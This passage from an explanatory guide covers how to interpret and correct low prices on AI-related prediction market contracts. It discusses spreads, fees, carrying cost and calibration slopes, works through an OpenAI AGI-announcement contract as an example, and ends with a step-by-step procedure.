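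Polymarket shows different figures for the same outcome even on a single page. For the leading outcome, the main list shows the midpoint, 66 percent, while the answers to common questions show the ask, 68 percent, and a written summary gives 62.8 percent. These differences are minor for the leader, but for the $2.00–2.25 trillion band, the ask is more than three times the bid.

The midpoints add up to almost exactly 100, which suggests that traders were not overpaying for YES across the page as a whole. There could still be a longshot bias, because overpriced longshots and an underpriced favorite can offset each other in the total. A midpoint also isn't any trader's estimate. If the cheapest seller in the lowest band withdrew and the next one asked for 5 cents, the midpoint would rise from 1.5 to 2.8 percent without any news or trades. Trading in that band had totaled only $12,323 since August.

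The same page shows why the official deadline can be a poor guide to carrying cost. The market could stay open until the end of 2027, but traders expected Anthropic to start marketing its shares to investors in mid-November. They could therefore expect their money back within weeks, so a 99-cent NO contract made more sense than it would have as a 14-month investment.

Wide gaps between the bid and ask are common at low prices. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) reports that the distance from the midpoint to the bid or ask was 6.5 to 9 percent of the price in the least likely tenth of Polymarket's contracts. It was 60 percent in the lowest Anthropic band. Dubach attributes the gaps more to a shortage of traders willing to post offers than to a behavioral bias. A buyer who pays the ask in such a market loses money on average even if the midpoint is exactly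 right.

### Price steps and fees

Exchanges also limit which prices traders can quote. Some Kalshi contracts are priced in whole cents throughout, and others in tenths of a cent below 10 cents. Polymarket usually uses steps of 1 cent or 0.1 cent. With whole-cent steps, no seller can ask less than 1 cent. If an event has a 0.1 percent chance, the only quote may be an ask of 1 cent, which overstates the chance tenfold if read as a probability.

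Fees make small corrections unprofitable. Polymarket charges takers

fee = C × rate × p × (1 − p)

where C is the number of contracts and p is the price in dollars. Makers pay nothing. The rate for Tech, the category that includes the Anthropic market, rose from 0.04 to 0.05 on 20 November 2026. A taker who buys 100 YES contracts at 5 cents now pays 24 cents on a $5 purchase, or nearly 5 percent. The buyer of 100 NO contracts at 95 cents pays the same 24 cents. If the true chance is 4 percent, that buyer gains $1 on average before the fee and 76 cents after it. If the true chance is 4.8 percent, the average gain is only 20 cents, which the fee wipes out. At this price, then, the fee protects errors of up to about a quarter of a cent, far less than a long carrying cost does.

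An older Kalshi fee schedule uses the same formula with a rate of 0.07 and rounds the total up to the next cent. 0xinsider, a website that covers prediction markets, lists matching charges for February 2026. At a price of 5 cents, the fee is 34 cents on 100 contracts and 1 cent, or 20 percent of the stake, on a single contract.

### The taste for buying YES

AI questions often concern one company, as the Anthropic market does. Bartlett and O'Hara separate such "single-name" contracts on Kalshi from those on broad quantities such as inflation or a stock index. Across the whole price range, single-name YES contracts cost more than how often they paid out justified. The makers who sold to these optimistic buyers earned 1.91 cents per contract on average, compared with 0.82 cents on the broad contracts.

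Makers won on 63.4 percent of single-name contracts, gaining 16.3 cents when they won and losing 23.1 cents when they lost. They usually held their positions until the outcome, so their profit came mainly from buyers overpaying for YES. According to Bartlett and O'Hara, Becker had already documented this overpayment from the takers' side. He called it the "Optimism Tax" and found it strongest in sports and entertainment. Neither result is specific to AI, but both give a reason to think a low YES price on an AI company may be too high.

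Contracts about a single person or company also attract people with private information, which can make a price more accurate. When Kalshi traders bet on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl, members of his stepson's fraternity learned of the family's plans and bought NO. The price of YES fell from about 70 cents to 30, and Bezos did not attend. An employee who knows an AI company's release date could move a price in the same way. A sudden fall to 5 cents may therefore be more informative than a price that has stayed near 5 cents for months.

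### Manifold and Metaculus

Manifold traders bet play money, called mana, so they give up no dollar interest, but a bet still ties up mana they could use elsewhere. A skilled trader who can earn 20 percent a year on other questions has no reason to buy NO on an event that has a 1 percent chance and resolves in a year unless YES is above 17.5 percent. Manifold has at times lent traders back part of the mana in their open bets, which lets them use some of it on other questions.

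Manifold also uses an automated market maker, a formula that quotes a price and trades with anyone. In a simple version, a pool holds YES and NO shares, the product of the two numbers stays fixed, and the price of YES is the number of NO shares divided by the total number of shares. If the pool started with 100 of each and the price is now 5 percent, a trader can raise it to 10 percent by spending about 10 mana on YES. Another trader would have to spend about 136 mana on NO to bring it back to 5 percent, and would make a profit of about 10 mana if the event doesn't happen. In a small pool, one small bet can double a low price, and few traders will find it worthwhile to reverse it.

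Metaculus has no prices, bids or carrying cost. Its users enter probabilities, and the site scores them with a logarithmic rule under which honest forecasts earn the best average score. But the rule gives little reward for precision at low probabilities. If an event has a true chance of 1 percent, entering 2 percent lowers the average score by only 0.003 points in natural logarithms, while entering 50 percent lowers it by 0.64. The site's minimum forecast was also 1 percent for years, and later 0.1 percent, so some older forecasts of 1 percent may come from people who thought the chance was smaller.

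The community forecast on Metaculus is a median that gives recent entries more weight. On a question with few forecasters, one person's choice between 1 and 5 percent can noticeably change the median. Old entries are especially a problem on questions with a deadline. Suppose an AI system has a 10 percent chance of passing some test during a year, with that chance spread evenly over the months. If it hasn't passed by the start of December, the remaining chance is about 0.9 percent. A forecast of 10 percent entered in January and never updated would then be more than ten times too high.

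## How should a forecaster correct a low price on an AI question?

In late May 2026, Polymarket traders were bidding 12 cents and asking 13 for YES on "OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do most of the work people do. The midpoint was 12.5 cents, slightly above the 10-cent cutoff that recent studies use for longshots. Trading since the market opened came to about $77,000. A forecaster has to know which event this price refers to before reading it as a 12.5 percent chance or lowering it to allow for the biases of prediction markets.

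### An announcement is not the same as AGI

Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi before 2027*, a page that tracks the market's trades, lists the contract's resolution criteria. YES pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces by 31 December 2026 that the company has created AGI. The main source is official information from OpenAI, but a consensus of credible reporting can also count. The criteria require an announcement but don't define AGI, so OpenAI could announce AGI even if most researchers disagree, or build a system that most researchers would call AGI and announce nothing.

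A similar Kalshi contract on OpenAI stood at 15 percent in early April 2026. According to Solflare's listing, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, OpenAI must announce that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the source for checking the outcome. Kalshi's market on whether any company will achieve AGI is stricter. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must explicitly state that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Describing a system as "AGI-like" or "AGI-level" does not qualify.

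The wording became important on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

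Those remarks could support either outcome. A company president is plausibly an official representative, and Brockman said he thought OpenAI was there, but he gave this as a personal view and did not make a formal declaration when asked. Press coverage doesn't settle it either. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, treats the remarks as a claim of AGI, and Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, says OpenAI itself thinks Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, writes that the company isn't officially calling the model AGI. Kalshi's stricter wording would leave less room for argument, because a welcome to an "era" does not explicitly state that a company has achieved anything.

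A trader in May had to allow for remarks like these. Suppose the trader saw a 5 percent chance of an explicit announcement and a 30 percent chance of an ambiguous remark without one. If an ambiguous remark had a one-in-four chance of counting, the contract would pay with probability

5% + 30% × 0.25 = 12.5%

The price would then be correct for the contract but more than twice the probability of an explicit announcement. Correcting for longshot bias can't fix that mismatch. After 3 September, the ambiguous remark was no longer hypothetical, so the May price was out of date even if it had been accurate in May. The calculations below use the May price only to show the method.

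### How much trading supports the price?

By mid-June, 504 traders had used the market, but recent trading was very light. Struct's 25 latest entries cover about six days and total roughly 330 contracts, worth about $41 at 12.5 cents each. Every trade involved at least one of two accounts. One was selling YES at 13 cents, and the other was selling NO at 88 cents, equivalent to bidding 12 cents for YES. So the 12.5-cent midpoint was little more than the average of these two accounts' offers.

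The price had also barely moved as the deadline approached. In late 2025, The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11 to 15 percent chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026. Suppose the chance was 12.5 percent on 1 January, spread evenly over the year. By late May, with 217 days left and no announcement, the chance for the rest of the year would have fallen to about 7.6 percent. A price still at 12.5 cents implies that traders thought an announcement had become about two thirds more likely per month, or that they had not fully allowed for the time that had passed. Rapid AI progress could justify a higher monthly chance, but if traders had neglected the passage of time, the price would be too high for a reason unrelated to longshot bias.

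### Correcting for carrying cost

One way to correct the price is to find the chance of an announcement at which a bet against it breaks even. A NO contract cost 88 cents in late May. Invested elsewhere at 4 percent a year, 88 cents would grow to about 90.1 cents in 217 days. Buying NO is therefore the better use of the money only if the chance of an announcement is below about 9.9 percent.

This figure is the lower limit of a range, not a best estimate. The same calculation for someone buying YES at 13 cents gives an upper limit of 13.3 percent. Polymarket's fee for accepting an offer, then about 0.4 cents per contract, widens the range to between 9.5 and 13.8 percent. Because only two accounts supplied most of the offers, even these limits depend on informed traders noticing the market.

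The correction shrinks as the deadline approaches. With 26 days left, someone buying NO at 88 cents would break even, before fees, if the chance of YES were about 11.8 percent. Carrying cost would then account for almost none of the YES price.

### Correcting with a calibration slope

The other approach uses the record of similar contracts. A calibration slope multiplies the log odds of a price, which is the same as raising the odds to a power. A price of 12.5 cents means odds of 1 to 7. With a slope of 1.2 and no other adjustment, the odds become 1 to 7^1.2, or about 1 to 10.3, which is a probability of 8.8 percent.

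The slope of 1.2 is only an illustration, because nobody has published one for AI contracts on Polymarket. The choice matters a great deal:

| Slope | Corrected probability | Basis for the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 14.8% | Hypothetical reverse bias |
| 1.00 | 12.5% | No correction |
| 1.06 | 11.3% | Le's average for Polymarket sports and for crypto |
| 1.20 | 8.8% | Illustration |
| 1.45 | 5.6% | Le's average for Polymarket politics |

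A company president's announcement is like a political event in that both depend on what a few people choose to say, but that similarity is a weak reason to cut the probability by more than half. The slope could also be below 1, which would mean that longshots are underpriced. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* cites earlier studies that found this reverse bias in some betting on baseball and ice hockey.

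Another correction with a single adjustable number is the Wang transform, which comes from insurance pricing. It converts the price to a position on the normal distribution's bell curve, moves it by a fixed amount λ, and converts it back:

corrected probability = Φ(Φ⁻¹(price) − λ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With λ = 0.2, a price of 12.5 cents again becomes about 8.8 percent. The two methods differ at high prices. The slope of 1.2 raises a price of 87.5 cents to 91.2 percent, while this Wang transform lowers it to 82.9 percent. The slope therefore corrects for a longshot bias, and the Wang transform corrects for a general tilt toward YES. A forecaster can't tell from a single low price which pattern applies.

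### Why the two corrections should not be combined

Subtracting the carrying cost before applying the slope can count that cost twice. Researchers estimate slopes by comparing raw prices with outcomes, so if carrying cost made those prices too high, the slope already includes its effect. For the OpenAI contract, making both corrections would lower the price from 12.5 cents to 9.9 percent and then to 6.6 percent.

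A forecaster could use both the slope and the carrying-cost correction if the slope came from prices already adjusted for carrying cost. Combining them would also do little harm when applying a slope from contracts close to expiry, which have almost no carrying cost, to a distant question. But that assumes the remaining bias is the same at both distances, and the Kalshi slopes by time to closing suggest that it often isn't. Choosing one method is safer in most cases. A slope is better when it comes from the same exchange, a similar subject and a similar time to closing. Without such a slope, carrying cost at least gives limits that depend on known quantities.

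### Does correcting prices make forecasts better?

A correction can describe past errors well and still fail to improve new forecasts. Qiu and Qiu tested this on Polymarket's daily temperature markets, where traders bet on which range a city's highest temperature will fall in. They fitted a flexible curve relating prices to outcomes in 1,585 events up to May 2026, chose their settings using June's events, and corrected the prices in 310 events from July.

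The corrected prices scored slightly better on all three accuracy measures, but none of the improvements was statistically significant. Average log loss, the measure that heavily penalizes giving a low probability to what happens, fell from 1.4450 to 1.4445. Most low and middling prices were already nearly right. Longshots were overpriced by only about 0.9 points two days before the day's peak temperature, while favorites were overpriced by about 10 points six hours before it.

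Qiu and Qiu also simulated betting $10 against each longshot 30 to 48 hours before the peak. The 11,924 NO bets won 97.8 percent of the time but overall lost 0.13 percent of the money bet, or 0.23 percent after fees. The simulation used average trading prices and left out the gap between bid and ask, so a real trader would probably have done worse.

A correction is easy to learn from weather markets because they settle every day under nearly identical rules. These markets may also need less correction, since their carrying cost is negligible. AI contracts that stay open for months could have larger errors, but those errors are much harder to measure. To distinguish a true rate of 8.8 percent from one of 12.5 percent, a researcher would need well over 200 independent contracts priced at 12.5 cents. AI contracts are rarely independent, because a single strong model can settle many of them at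 once.

Data from all of Polymarket suggest that prices near 0 or 100 cents usually need only a small correction. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases at 90 cents or more, which include bets against longshots, paid out 0.27 to 0.82 percentage points more often than their prices implied, depending on how the average was weighted. Errors of that size matter to a trader who makes thousands of bets, but seldom to someone deciding whether an event has a 4 or 5 percent chance.

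### When lowering an AI price would be a mistake

Forecasters have repeatedly given low probabilities to advances in AI that then happened. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) about AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6 percent, according to the institute's 2025 review. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

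One surprise does not prove that 2.3 percent was unreasonable, since events with that probability happen about once in 43 tries. But both groups also underestimated scores on several AI benchmarks. These misses are weaker evidence than several independent errors would be, because they all resulted from faster progress than the forecasters expected. Still, lowering the forecasts would have made them less accurate. A slope of 1.2 would have reduced the superforecasters' 2.3 percent to 1.1 percent.

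Later forecasts were better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed predictions for 2025 and found that forecasts of benchmark scores were broadly close, while AI companies' revenue grew much faster than forecasters expected. In 2023, Metaculus analyzed its resolved AI questions and found that its forecasts beat chance. That result is mainly of historical interest, because both the technology and the forecasters have changed since.

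Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI benchmark scores for the following June. The forecasters were too optimistic about how well image classifiers would resist deliberately misleading images, although they underestimated the best system's score on a set of competition mathematics problems, expecting about 13 percent when it scored about 50 percent. Some traders also expected AGI too early. Polymarket's version of the OpenAI contract for 2025 had $358,000 of trading, and its last YES trades were at 0.1 cents, according to Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi in 2025*.

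The record is most relevant to questions about capabilities, such as whether an AI system will pass a test by a certain date. It is weaker evidence about announcements, laws and company deals, which can lag far behind the technology or never happen. It also consists mostly of forecasts that people made without buying anything. Those forecasters could underestimate AI progress while traders overpaid for longshots, and on a capability question the two errors would partly cancel. A forecaster who corrects only for the longshot bias could then turn a roughly accurate price into one that is too low.

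Informed buying is another reason for caution, because the contract may be worth more than its price. In a market as thin as the OpenAI one, a purchase of a few hundred dollars could come from someone who knows the company's plans or just from an enthusiast. A price rise that lasts after other traders have had time to sell is better evidence of informed buying than a single jump.

Large corrections also carry more risk than small ones. Suppose a market prices an event at 12.5 percent and that price is right. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, cutting the forecast to 2 percent adds about 0.13 points to the average penalty, while cutting it to 8.8 percent adds less than 0.01. If the true chance is instead 2 percent, leaving the forecast at 12.5 percent adds about 0.07.

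### A procedure for low prices

1. Read the resolution criteria and write down the exact event that pays. If an ambiguous statement could count, estimate that chance separately. If the contract's event differs from the one of interest, adjust for the difference before considering any bias.

2. Record the current bid, ask and date, and check how much people have traded recently. Use the midpoint if the gap is narrow, and keep both ends if it is wide. Discard a price that predates important news.

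3. Check whether the price has fallen as the deadline approached. If it hasn't, look for news that would explain why.

4. Choose one correction. Use a calibration slope if one exists for the same exchange, a similar subject and a similar time to closing. Otherwise calculate the carrying-cost limits. If the deadline is only weeks away and no suitable slope exists, leave the price alone.

5. Look for reasons to raise the number, such as a sustained rise in the price, strong results from recent models or a capability question on which past forecasts were too low. Make a large change only if evidence about the event itself supports it.

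6. Report a single number if the reasonable methods agree to within a point or two, and a range if they don't. For the OpenAI contract in late May, "about 9 to 13 percent that the contract pays" would have been fair. Write "below 5 percent" when the ask and every reasonable corrected figure are under 5 percent but the evidence can't separate 1 percent from 4. If a decision depends on that difference, the market price is not enough, and the forecaster needs a separate estimate of the event's chance.
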